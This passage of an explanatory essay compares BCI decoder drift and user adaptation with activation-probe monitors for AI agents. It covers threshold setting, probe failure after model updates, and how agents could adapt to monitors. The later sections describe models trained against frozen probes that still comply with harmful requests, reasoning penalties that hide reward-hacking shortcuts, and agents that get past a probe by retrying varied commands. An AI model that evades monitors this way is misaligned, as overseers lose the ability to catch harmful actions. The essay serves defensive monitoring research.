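p / (1 − p) > N / M

If missing a harmful call is 1,000 times as bad as halting a harmless one, the monitor should halt any call whose odds of being harmful are better than 1 to 1,000. Most of the calls it halts could then be harmless, but this policy would still do the least harm on average, counting both misses and needless halts.

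The probability that a probe reports is usually wrong for this purpose. Sarfati trained the probe on equal numbers of overwrites and harmless commands, so its scores reflect a world in which half of all calls are overwrites. If the scores are otherwise well calibrated, one can correct them for the true share of harmful calls, r:

odds that the call is harmful = e^score × r / (1 − r)

At Sarfati's threshold of 0.8413, e^score is about 2.3. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the odds that a call scoring at the threshold is harmful are about 1 to 4,300. Halting that call makes sense only if missing a harmful call is more than 4,300 times as bad as halting a harmless one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold should be about 2.3 instead. The successful Sphinx overwrite scored 3.63, so the monitor would still flag it at that higher threshold.

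At the original threshold, the monitor would raise about 180 false alarms for every real one, so it would do more good than harm if missing a harmful call were more than about 180 times as bad as halting a harmless one. This ratio is much lower than 4,300 because it averages over all the alarms, and calls that score far above the threshold are much more likely to be harmful than calls that barely reach it. A monitor can therefore be worth using even if its threshold is too low.

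Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests far outnumber attacks, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, it would count about 1,000 times as much. In the measure they used to compare methods, they gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of only 2, because they were willing to accept some of these.

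An operator could similarly set a different threshold for each tool. A needless halt is about equally disruptive whether the agent wants to edit a file or send an email, but a harmful file edit is easier to undo. An operator who doesn't know how often agents attempt harmful actions could start from the number of alarms that staff can review. If staff can review 20 alarms a day and the agents make 100,000 calls a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.02% of calls. Sarfati recommends setting the threshold on harmless calls from the same kind of prompts that the agent will receive in use. Even then, the threshold may be wrong after the model changes.

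People who use an implant can often judge for themselves which errors matter more. Candrea and colleagues switched to the looser voting rule because their participant preferred to have more of his attempts detected, even with more false clicks. He had to repeat missed clicks and delete wrong letters himself. With an agent, missed detections and false alarms may affect different people. A customer whose task stops may want a high threshold, while the people whose data the agent could delete may want a low one.

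## What happens to the monitor when the model changes?

Researchers fit a probe's weights and threshold to the activations of one model. If the operator updates that model, the activations change, and the old probe may miss more harmful actions or stop more harmless ones. BCI researchers call this problem drift. The signals from an implant change even when nobody touches the device, so researchers recalibrate by refitting the decoder or its threshold.

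### Why an implant's signals drift

Many of the most accurate BCIs use arrays of fine electrodes to record individual neurons in the cortex. The electrodes shift slightly against the surrounding tissue, so the neurons that an electrode detects can change within days or even hours, according to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*. Electrodes also degrade, and neurons can change how they respond. *Classifying Intracortical Brain-Machine Interface Signal Disruptions Based on System Performance* reports that a temporary disruption can reduce a decoder's accuracy to chance within half an hour.

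To measure drift over a longer period, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions over five years with a paralysed man known as T5. He controlled a cursor by attempting to move his hand. The researchers distinguished two kinds of drift:

- In a baseline shift, a neuron's average firing rate changes, but the neuron still responds to the same directions of movement.
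- In a tuning change, the neuron starts to respond to different directions, or responds more or less strongly.

A baseline shift adds the same error to every decoded movement, which pulls the cursor to one side. Software can correct this by tracking each neuron's average firing rate and subtracting it. After a tuning change, the decoder needs new weights. In one example, an old decoder with updated averages explained none of the variation in T5's intended movements, while a newly fitted decoder explained 53%.

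Both kinds of drift built up quickly. One to two weeks after the team fitted a decoder, the constant error was typically 79% as strong as T5's hardest push towards a target, which would make the cursor almost impossible to control. Even with that error removed, a decoder explained only 21% of the variation, compared with 39% within a session.

*Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) examines how decoders perform without recalibration. Two people used unchanged decoders to move a cursor, and the team measured error as the angle between the decoded direction and the direction of the target. Random movements would average 90°. For participant T11, the error averaged about 27° over the first three months and 88° in later sessions, up to day 142. For T5, it rose from about 40° to 59° within 28 days. Both participants had a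 brief recovery after their control had worsened, so one good session does not show that a decoder is reliable again.

The team also looked for a way to detect drift without knowing what the user intended. They measured how much the distribution of neural activity and decoder output over one minute differed from the distribution during a period of good control. This difference tracked the angle error closely for T11 (r = 0.93) and less closely for T5 (r = 0.72). A BCI could use this measure to time its recalibration.

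### How BCIs recalibrate

In supervised recalibration, the standard method, the user follows instructions, such as to move the cursor to a series of targets. The system uses each target's position to label the new signals with the intended direction, then refits the decoder. Users may have to do this every day, and they cannot use the device for anything else during recalibration.

A less disruptive method infers past targets from where the user ended up. When someone selects a button, the software assumes they were heading for it over the preceding seconds. It labels each of those moments with the direction from the cursor to the button, then refits the decoder. Wilson and colleagues extended this method to use the cursor's whole path, so it also works when the user selects nothing. Their software estimates the most likely target at each moment and how likely it is, then gives more weight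 to the labels that are more likely to be right.

In a simulation of 60 days of drift, daily refitting with this method kept the average time to reach a target at 1.50 seconds, about the same as supervised recalibration (1.54 seconds). Refitting only once, after all 60 days, gave an average of 7.91 seconds, not much better than a decoder that kept its original weights (9.57 seconds). Daily refitting works because the user sees the cursor go wrong and steers it back, and these corrections reveal what the user intended as long as they still reach most targets. T5 then used the method for a month without supervised retraining, and it consistently did better than a decoder with only baseline correction.

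Another approach keeps the decoder fixed and transforms the signals to suit it. Neurons in the same area tend to vary together, so a few shared patterns account for much of the activity of a hundred neurons. In *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020) identified these patterns on a reference day and again after the recordings had changed. They then rotated the new patterns to line up with the old ones and passed the result to the old decoder. In monkeys, this restored good control after severe and abrupt changes and could outperform supervised recalibration.

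The method relies on some electrodes still recording the same signals as before, and a rotation cannot undo nonlinear changes. A later method, NoMAD, is also designed to match how neural activity evolves over time. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes it as mapping changing signals onto a consistent set of neural dynamics. Such methods rely on the brain keeping a stable underlying structure. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) found support for this in two people who imagined reaching movements over periods of 1,106 and 871 days.

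Alignment did less well when Wilson and colleagues chained it from day to day in their simulation. After 60 days, reaching a target took about twice as long as with supervised recalibration. Each day's alignment added a small error, and the method could not remove errors from earlier days. Inferred targets provide a correction for these errors because they come from what the user did.

Implants that produce text can get their corrections from language models. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* with T5 as he attempted to write sentences by hand. A neural network converted his brain activity into letters, and language models turned the letters into the most plausible sentence. The system then retrained the network, treating that sentence as the correct answer and mixing in older data so that the network would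 keep what it had learned. Each update took about 9 seconds, compared with 36 seconds to write a sentence.

Over 403 days, the system got 6.16% of words wrong with these updates and 26.51% without them. An alignment method like Degenhart and colleagues' barely helped on the same recordings, perhaps because handwriting involves more patterns of activity than moving a cursor. The language models mattered most, since 19.22% of characters were wrong when Fan and colleagues retrained the network on its own uncorrected letters, compared with 4.80% in the full system. The method could also suit speech implants, which produce sentences too, but Fan and colleagues did not test one.

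Recent results from home use are encouraging. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor implant for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. Nature Asia (2026) reports that communication was stable and accurate without help from researchers, although carers needed some training. Electrodes on the brain's surface are another way to improve stability. Each one sums the activity of many thousands of neurons, so losing a few matters less, but the signal is less detailed. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual*, a man with ALS used such an implant for three months without recalibration.

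It is unclear how far these results apply to other people. Hahn (2025) notes that nearly all human reports on arrays that record single neurons cover only one or two participants. The same participant, T5, appears in the studies by Wilson, Pun and Fan.

### Frozen probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested what happens to a probe when only the model changes. Duan trained four kinds of probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B activations at the last token of the prompt, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and applied the same probes to the new activations.

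Some updates were quantizations, which store a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The others were fine-tunes, which train the model further on new examples. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. An operator can keep this addition separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains the addition on top of a quantized model. Counting each combination of model, update, probe type, layer and training run as one case, the results for 2,520 cases were:

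| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three groups of methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave most of the activations that a probe uses nearly unchanged too. The many cases come from only 21 updated models, so the evidence is narrower than it looks.

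How often a probe degraded also varied with what it detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Some fine-tunes taught models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain why those probes did worst. But other fine-tunes trained models on refusal, and the refusal probes held up well. An operator therefore cannot tell whether a probe will keep working after an update just from whether the update targets the behaviour it detects.

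Fine-tuning usually left the information in the activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and these probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The fine-tune had moved the signal away from the direction the old probes measured, much as a tuning change does in the brain.

Duan repaired the old probes with a method similar to the alignment of neural activity. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a linear map from the new model's activations to the old model's, and applied the old probes to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cases tested, 105 needed no repair, and the method repaired the other 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the actual recovery was much better than it required. For example, the personal-information probes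 had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair.

Duan also trained a predictor to rank probes by how badly an update would affect them, using only information from before the update was tested. For kinds of update it had not seen, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The ranking could help an operator choose which probes to retest first, but it cannot replace retesting.

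AUROC may understate the damage, judging by some of Duan's figures. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts they detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

### A stable AUROC with the wrong threshold

Duan did not measure the false-positive rate when the operator also keeps the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured it for 16 updates between publicly available models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model while keeping the probe and threshold. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which gave 18 main cases.

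The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of these cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. The two most extreme cases both involved versions of Mistral-7B:

| Update | False-positive rate | Catch rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-tuned model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Instruction-tuned v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell to about 1/18 of its old level | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

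After the first update, the probe would have stopped about one harmless request in seven. After the second, it would have missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones. Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC, would have passed the probe in all 18 cases, including these two.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the scores of harmless calls follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of harmful calls follow one centred on 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the harmless calls. Now suppose that an update adds or subtracts the same amount from every score, while the threshold stays where it was:

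| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1 | Every score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

If a model update adds the same vector d to the activations for every call, the scores from a linear probe with weights w all change by w·d. Adding 1 to every score, for example, leaves AUROC unchanged because the calls stay in the same order, but it puts many harmless calls over the threshold. The equivalent in a BCI is a baseline shift, which biases every decoded movement in the same direction.

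Real updates can also widen or narrow the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores could account for the new false-positive rates. In 63 tests on the later group of updates, the rate calculated from both changes was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate 90.5% of the time. The rate calculated from the change in the average alone was that close 73.0% of the time.

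Low false-positive rates are especially sensitive to shifts in scores. In the example, a rise of 1 in every score would multiply a 5% rate by about 5, a 1% rate by about 9 and a 0.01% rate by about 33. Shire and Kim saw the same tendency at the two rates they tested. The false-positive rate at least doubled in five cases with thresholds set for 5%, compared with ten at the lower rate. Because harmful calls are rare, a pre-action monitor may need a rate far below 1%, where even a small shift could greatly increase false positives.

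The kind of update may also matter. Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine cases, most of which compared a base model, trained only to continue text, with its instruction-tuned release. Most of the other nine compared successive instruction-tuned versions. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the kind of update.

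In a more controlled test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on different datasets. After only 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for a general dataset. The effect was no larger after 400 steps, so keeping a fine-tune short doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

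Even an increase much smaller than the largest could make an agent's monitor impractical. If an update tripled the false-positive rate of Sarfati's overwrite probe, about 67% of 21-call episodes would have a false alarm, up from about 30%, again assuming independent errors.

### Realigning activations or resetting the threshold

Duan showed that realignment restores a probe's ranking of cases, but a monitor also needs the right threshold. Shire and Kim therefore measured the false-positive rate after realignment in 27 settings, including their own fine-tunes. When they restricted the realignment map to rotations and reflections, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 13 settings. With a more flexible map, it was off by that much in all 27. A map can reproduce the old activations well on average and still be wrong for the few harmless prompts with the highest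 scores, which determine the false-positive rate.

Resetting the threshold worked much better for this purpose. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In the first nine cases, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This method needs no new labels, because the operator already knows that the stored prompts are harmless.

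A new threshold cannot improve the ranking, though. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update. If a fine-tune damaged the ranking as badly as one did for some of Duan's personal-information probes, a reset would keep the false-positive rate at 1%, but the probe would miss many more real cases. An operator should check both the ranking and the false-positive rate. If the ranking has worsened, the probe needs realignment or retraining, and then a new threshold.

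LoRA fine-tuning damaged the ranking more in Duan's tests, where the median fall in AUROC was about 0.037, than in Shire and Kim's, where it was 0.009. The two papers used different models, data and tasks, and Duan's probes read one token while Shire and Kim averaged the activations over many. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the gap.

The choice of harmless cases also matters. Shire and Kim tried a correction like the one BCIs use for baseline shifts, recalculating each activation's average and spread from recent traffic. Only 1% of this traffic was harmful, and the false-positive rate rose to about 5 to 24 times its target. The probe's training data had been half harmful, so its original averages fell midway between harmless and harmful prompts. Recalculating the averages from mostly harmless traffic shifted ordinary prompts to that midpoint, much closer to the harmful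 side. The correction worked far better when the new data had the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts as the training data.

### Sudden updates and gradual drift

A model's weights change only when someone changes them, so the operator can keep the old version in use until the probe has passed its tests on the new one. A brain changes continuously and without warning, so a BCI may already be performing badly by the time anyone recalibrates it.

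An operator can also run identical prompts through the old and new models and match their activations case by case. BCI researchers cannot go back and record from the brain as it was last month, so their alignment methods have to match overall patterns of activity from different days. Errors also don't have to build up over repeated alignments, because an operator who keeps the original model can align each new version directly to it. But this might work poorly after many updates, just as BCI alignment methods failed across long gaps. Duan and Shire and Kim tested only one update at a time, so their results don't show how well it would work after many.

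Even with fixed weights, an agent's activations can change as its tasks, tools and instructions change. This drift can happen gradually and without warning, as it can in a brain. Some of Google DeepMind's probes, for instance, raised far more false alarms on very long prompts. Operators could watch for such changes with a measure like the one Pun and colleagues developed, but many changes in the signals do no harm. Shire and Kim tried a statistical test for any change in the scores of harmless prompts. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it detected 97% of the harmful changes but raised an alarm for almost half of the harmless ones. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold detected 94% of the harmful changes and raised an alarm for 11% of the harmless ones.

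Neither paper tested probes that predict an agent's next action. Apart from a small check by Duan on probes that read responses, both papers used probes that classify prompts. Prompts stay the same when the model changes, but an agent's history includes its own reasoning and commands, which a new model may write differently. Replaying the old model's episodes would put the new model in situations it might never create. To reset the threshold of a pre-action monitor, an operator should probably run the new agent on a stored set of harmless tasks and collect new scores.

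The harness can label these runs automatically, using what the agent did as the label for what it was about to do. This is similar to how a BCI infers past targets, but the harness's record of changed files is more reliable than a guess about where a cursor was headed. In normal use, however, if the monitor blocks every call it flags, there is no record of which of those calls were harmless. The operator would have to let the flagged calls run in a sandbox or have someone review them. A language model could also label the finished commands, but Fan and colleagues found that the retrained decoder made more errors as they added more errors to its labels.

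## What happens when the monitored system adapts to the monitor?

A probe can stop working after an unrelated model update, or because the monitored system has learned from the probe's output. Learning of this kind requires a closed loop, where the decoder's output feeds back to the system it reads and changes that system's behaviour. A BCI in live use is always a closed loop, because users see what the device does and adjust. Their learning usually makes the device work better, whereas an AI agent's learning could make a monitor work worse, even if nobody intends this.

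### How users learn a decoder

*Operant Conditioning of Cortical Unit Activity* (Fetz, 1969) showed that monkeys can learn to control the firing rate of a single neuron. They received a food pellet when a neuron in the motor cortex fired fast enough, and they could usually see or hear a signal that tracked its firing rate. After several sessions, they could raise the activity of newly found neurons by 50% to 500%. This control can be quite specific. In *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning*, monkeys raised one neuron's firing rate while lowering that of another recorded through the same electrode.

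According to *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning*, Fetz later pointed out that training neurons through feedback is essentially the same as using a BCI. A BCI only adds an algorithm that converts the activity into commands for a device. Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues (2014) describe two ways to build a BCI in *Bidirectional control of a one-dimensional robotic actuator by operant conditioning*. The designer can record many neurons and decode what the user intends, or fix a rule and let a few neurons adapt to it. Arduin's team took the second approach with rats, which had to use one neuron at a time to steer a water bottle towards their mouths.

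Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, studied what happens when a decoder stays the same for weeks. They fitted a linear decoder while two monkeys moved their arms, then had the monkeys use it to control a cursor with brain activity alone. The decoder used 15 neurons in one monkey and 10 in the other. They made sure they were recording the same neurons every day, for up to 19 days.

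Both monkeys became faster and more accurate. In the 19-day experiment, performance levelled off after day 8, and from then on 14 of the 15 neurons kept responding to the same directions. The monkey could control the cursor accurately from the first minutes of each session. The learned pattern involved the whole group of neurons. When the researchers removed three neurons from the decoder, accuracy fell by more than half.

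Some decoders are much harder to learn than others, but a user who can't learn one in a single session may be able to after several days. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded from dozens of neurons while monkeys controlled a cursor, and found that about ten patterns accounted for most of the activity the neurons shared. When the team changed the decoder partway through a session, the monkeys learned within hours to use decoders that linked these existing patterns to new cursor movements. They made much less progress with decoders that required combinations of activity outside those patterns. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, Oby, Golub and colleagues (2019) gave monkeys several days of practice, and the monkeys produced new combinations.

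### When the user and the decoder both learn

Many BCI researchers refit the decoder at the start of each day. Ganguly and Carmena suggest that this probably forced users to learn a new mapping every time. A decoder that adapts during use can cause a further problem, because the decoder and the user may both try to correct the same error.

Suppose that a cursor moves 20° to the right of where the user aims. The user can compensate by aiming 20° further left, or the software can rotate the output 20° to the left. If both do this at once, the cursor ends up 20° too far left. If both then correct the new error in full, the cursor goes back to 20° too far right, and they can chase each other indefinitely. More generally, if the user corrects a share u of the error in each round and the decoder corrects a share d, then

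next error = (1 − u − d) × current error

If the user and the software each correct half of an error at the same time, it disappears in one round. If each corrects all of it, the error changes sign every round and never shrinks. Learning at different speeds helps prevent this. In the simulation by Wilson and colleagues, for example, the user steered the cursor back immediately, while the software refitted the decoder once a day.

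The user may be working hard to make up for a poor decoder, so a small error does not prove that the user and decoder have settled on a good solution. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) notes recent evidence that changing a decoder can alter the user's effort even when performance barely changes.

User learning also explains why a decoder's accuracy on recorded data poorly predicts its performance in live use. For example, one decoder might always err 20° to the right, while another errs 20° to the left or right at random. Both have an average absolute error of 20° on recorded data, but in live use the user can learn to cancel only the constant error, because the random one is unpredictable.

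Ganguly and Carmena shuffled the weights of a decoder for 41 neurons, so that they no longer matched the right neurons. The shuffled decoder could not reliably predict the position of the monkey's limb. But the monkeys learned to operate shuffled decoders anyway, as Lebedev (2017) points out in a commentary. Researchers who tested such a decoder only on recorded data would have rejected it, even though it worked after the monkeys practiced with it.

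Sarfati's probe has been tested only on recorded episodes in which no monitor blocked a call, so its 93.8% catch rate was measured on agents that had no chance to respond to it. A BCI can work better in live use than on recordings because the user helps it. An agent has no such reason to help a monitor, so a monitor could do worse in live use.

### Improving the wrong measure

Nagarajan is mainly concerned with BCIs in which AI helps to complete the user's output, for instance by finishing a sentence. Such a system could learn that users quickly accept fluent suggestions, then offer sentences that are more fluent but further from what the user meant. Nagarajan calls this neuroadaptive overfitting: the system adapts to short-term signs of success while drifting away from the user's lasting goals. As the assistance adapts,

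ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

where ΔP is the change in a short-term measure, such as typing speed, and ΔG is the change in a goal set in advance, such as how faithfully the text expresses the user's meaning.

The definition covers only cases where the assistance changes over repeated use in response to signals such as the user's brain activity or acceptance of suggestions, so it excludes a fixed system that helps too much. The harm must also come from the assistance rather than from decoding errors. Nagarajan proposes separating these causes by giving the same decoded signals to several versions of the assistance and comparing the results. Researchers could also withdraw the assistance gradually to see how well the user performs without it. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no estimate of how common the failure is.

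A monitor for AI agents could go wrong in a similar way, though Nagarajan does not discuss this. Suppose staff dismiss most alarms within seconds, and the operator keeps retraining the monitor to avoid the kinds of alarm that staff dismiss. If tired staff also dismissed some real alarms, the monitor learns not to raise alarms like those either, and the falling number of dismissals looks like an improvement. To notice this, the operator needs evidence that does not depend on staff decisions, such as the harness's record of what each command did.

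### How an agent could adapt

The model behind an agent could adapt to a monitor in three ways:

- **Training:** the developer trains the model in a way that rewards low monitor scores, deliberately or by accident.
- **Feedback within a task:** the monitor blocks a call, and the agent sees this and tries something else.
- **Selection:** the developer compares several versions of a model and keeps the one that raises the fewest alarms.

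These can all happen even if the model has no information about the monitor and no goal of deceiving it. The evidence is by far the strongest for adaptation through training. Some indirect evidence supports adaptation through feedback within a task, but no published study appears to have directly tested selection by alarm count.

### Training against probes

Training can teach models to evade some probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines whether developers can use probes to improve models' behaviour without teaching the models to evade them. The researchers, at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, worked with two models that readily complied with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B that they had modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and the other was Mistral 7B, which its developers had not trained to refuse.

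At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote replies, and probes scored the activations for harmfulness. Training then adjusted the model to lower those scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests. The probes did not measure the model's behaviour directly, and the researchers used no examples of good refusals.

They compared three ways of handling the probes. Frozen probes stayed the same throughout. Continuously updated probes kept their weights after each training step but received further fitting on the model's new activations. Retrained probes started again from scratch after each step. Afterwards, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each trained model to see whether harmfulness was still readable. The results for training against a single linear probe were:

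| Probe used in training | Harmful behaviour | New probe's AUROC, Mistral 7B | New probe's AUROC, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | High | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Stayed high | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Fell substantially | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | Fell substantially | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With frozen probes, the training objective reached its ideal value, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every setting. Scores for harmful and harmless replies had both dropped, so harmful replies fell below the threshold even though the two groups' scores remained distinct. Some ordinary model updates have a similar effect. A new threshold might have made the frozen probe work again, but the researchers fitted new probes instead.

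The updated probes had to change so much to keep up with the model that, by the end, their weights pointed up to about 90° away from their original directions. This is a version of the two-learner problem, with the model moving away from the probe and the probe following. Updating the probes helped because the model could no longer lower its probe score just by shifting its activations past a fixed boundary.

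The team also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, this time for 30 steps. They measured honesty by whether the model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, and to 0.75 with groups of linear probes, all of which the model had to satisfy. New probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The chosen versions of all three models kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

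The reduction in harmfulness came with odd behaviour. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model wrote a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. The chosen models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies, and many replies, especially from Mistral, were garbled. A probe can penalize a bad reply without specifying what a good one would be. After the honesty training, however, replies stayed coherent.

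The claim that monitoring survived also needs qualifying. The AUROC figures in the table come from running the new probes on harmful and harmless replies from a public dataset, not on replies that the trained model had written. They show that the model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but a monitor has to recognize when the model itself is about to do harm. In one of the model's harmless recipes, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but such scores could equally cause a false alarm.

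Information can also be easy to find in one layer but harder to find in another. In the retrained setting, for example, some later layers became less readable. The study used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, short training runs and no tool calls. It is still an open question whether the results would hold under stronger training pressure.

The researchers address whether developers should train on such signals at all. They cite Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who argues that developers never should, because a model may learn to fool the tools used to check it. They reject this as a blanket rule and agree with Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that the benefits and risks deserve more study. Their results with frozen probes still support part of Mowshowitz's concern, since a developer who watched only the training score would have concluded that the models had become safe.

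### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally put similar pressure on a model's written reasoning. A penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) also affected what the model wrote before answering.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model (main passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026). Over that run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

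In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

The 61% figure may overstate how much a monitor would miss, because it counts language rather than shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise reflects their true number, it would have taken about 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that read the reasoning could still have caught most shortcuts, but about four times as many as at the start would have gone unmentioned.

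Losing this trace can make reward hacking harder to detect. According to *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by coding agents during the training of a frontier model. GPT-4o was much better at detecting it when it could read the agents' reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs.

Google's figures concern written reasoning, not activations, so they do not show whether a probe could have detected the silent shortcuts. A probe might have, since Sarfati's overwrite probe remained accurate when the model wrote no reasoning, and harmfulness stayed readable in the models that the ETH team trained against frozen probes. But nobody had trained Sarfati's model to avoid mentioning its actions. Researchers could test this by running a probe on saved versions of a model from a run like Google's and checking whether the probe's scores still separate silent shortcuts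 from honest solutions.

Developers also need to know early in training which behaviour a penalty is encouraging. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. When the penalty is based on a monitor's score, an agent can reduce it by avoiding the harmful action or by taking the action while keeping the score low. Only avoiding the action makes the agent safer, so developers would need to compare how common each behaviour becomes during training.

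### Feedback within a task

A model's weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, but its activations depend on the prompt. When a harness blocks a call, the refusal becomes part of that prompt and can affect everything the agent does next, especially if it includes the reason for the block.

Models sometimes take monitoring into account. OpenAI published an example in which a model had instructions not to write code for its calculations. The model considered doing so anyway, but reasoned that someone would see the code run, so it decided to follow the instruction. The example does not show that the model could change what a probe detected in its activations. Baldelli and colleagues tested that kind of control in their adapted BCI experiment and found it was limited.

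Even without such control, an agent could get past a monitor by trying repeatedly. Sarfati's probe missed 6.2% of overwrites. If an agent tried ten different commands to make the same forbidden change, and each had an independent 6.2% chance of being missed, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.938¹⁰, or 47%. Repeating an identical command would not help, because it would produce similar activations and get a similar score. But an agent that varies its approach after each failure, as a good software engineer would, might eventually find a command that the probe misses.

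The calculation suggests that an operator should measure the catch rate per attempted outcome as well as per call. In a test, the harness would block flagged calls, let the agent continue, and record whether the forbidden change ever happened. An agent that keeps trying would make that change much more often than one that gives up after one block, even if the probe were equally accurate on each call.

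### Choosing models by their alarms

Developers usually train several versions of a model and choose one to release. If they prefer versions that trigger fewer alarms, they may choose a safer model, or one on which the monitor is less accurate. The second outcome is possible even if no version has learned to evade the monitor, because the developers are selecting for low scores, whatever the cause.

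The Mistral update that Shire and Kim tested, from version 0.1 to 0.2, shows how misleading an alarm count could be. The update lowered both the probe's false-positive rate and its catch rate. For 100,000 requests of which 100 were harmful, the measured rates would give:

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 999 | about 56 |
| Harmful requests caught | 74 | 37 |
| Harmful requests missed | 26 | 63 |
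| Total alarms | 1,073 | about 93 |

Both columns have the same number of harmful requests, but the monitor would miss more than twice as many of them with the new version. Total alarms would fall by more than 90%, so a developer who looked only at that total might conclude that the new version was much safer. Mistral did not choose its update this way, but the figures show that ordinary differences between versions are large enough to mislead a developer who did.

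Developers could compare versions more fairly by resetting the probe's threshold for each one, then measuring how many known harmful cases the probe catches. For agents, they could also run every version on the same tasks in a sandbox and count the harmful actions in the harness's records. These counts do not depend on the probe, so a version would not look safer just because its activations are harder for the probe to read.

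### A user who wants to be understood

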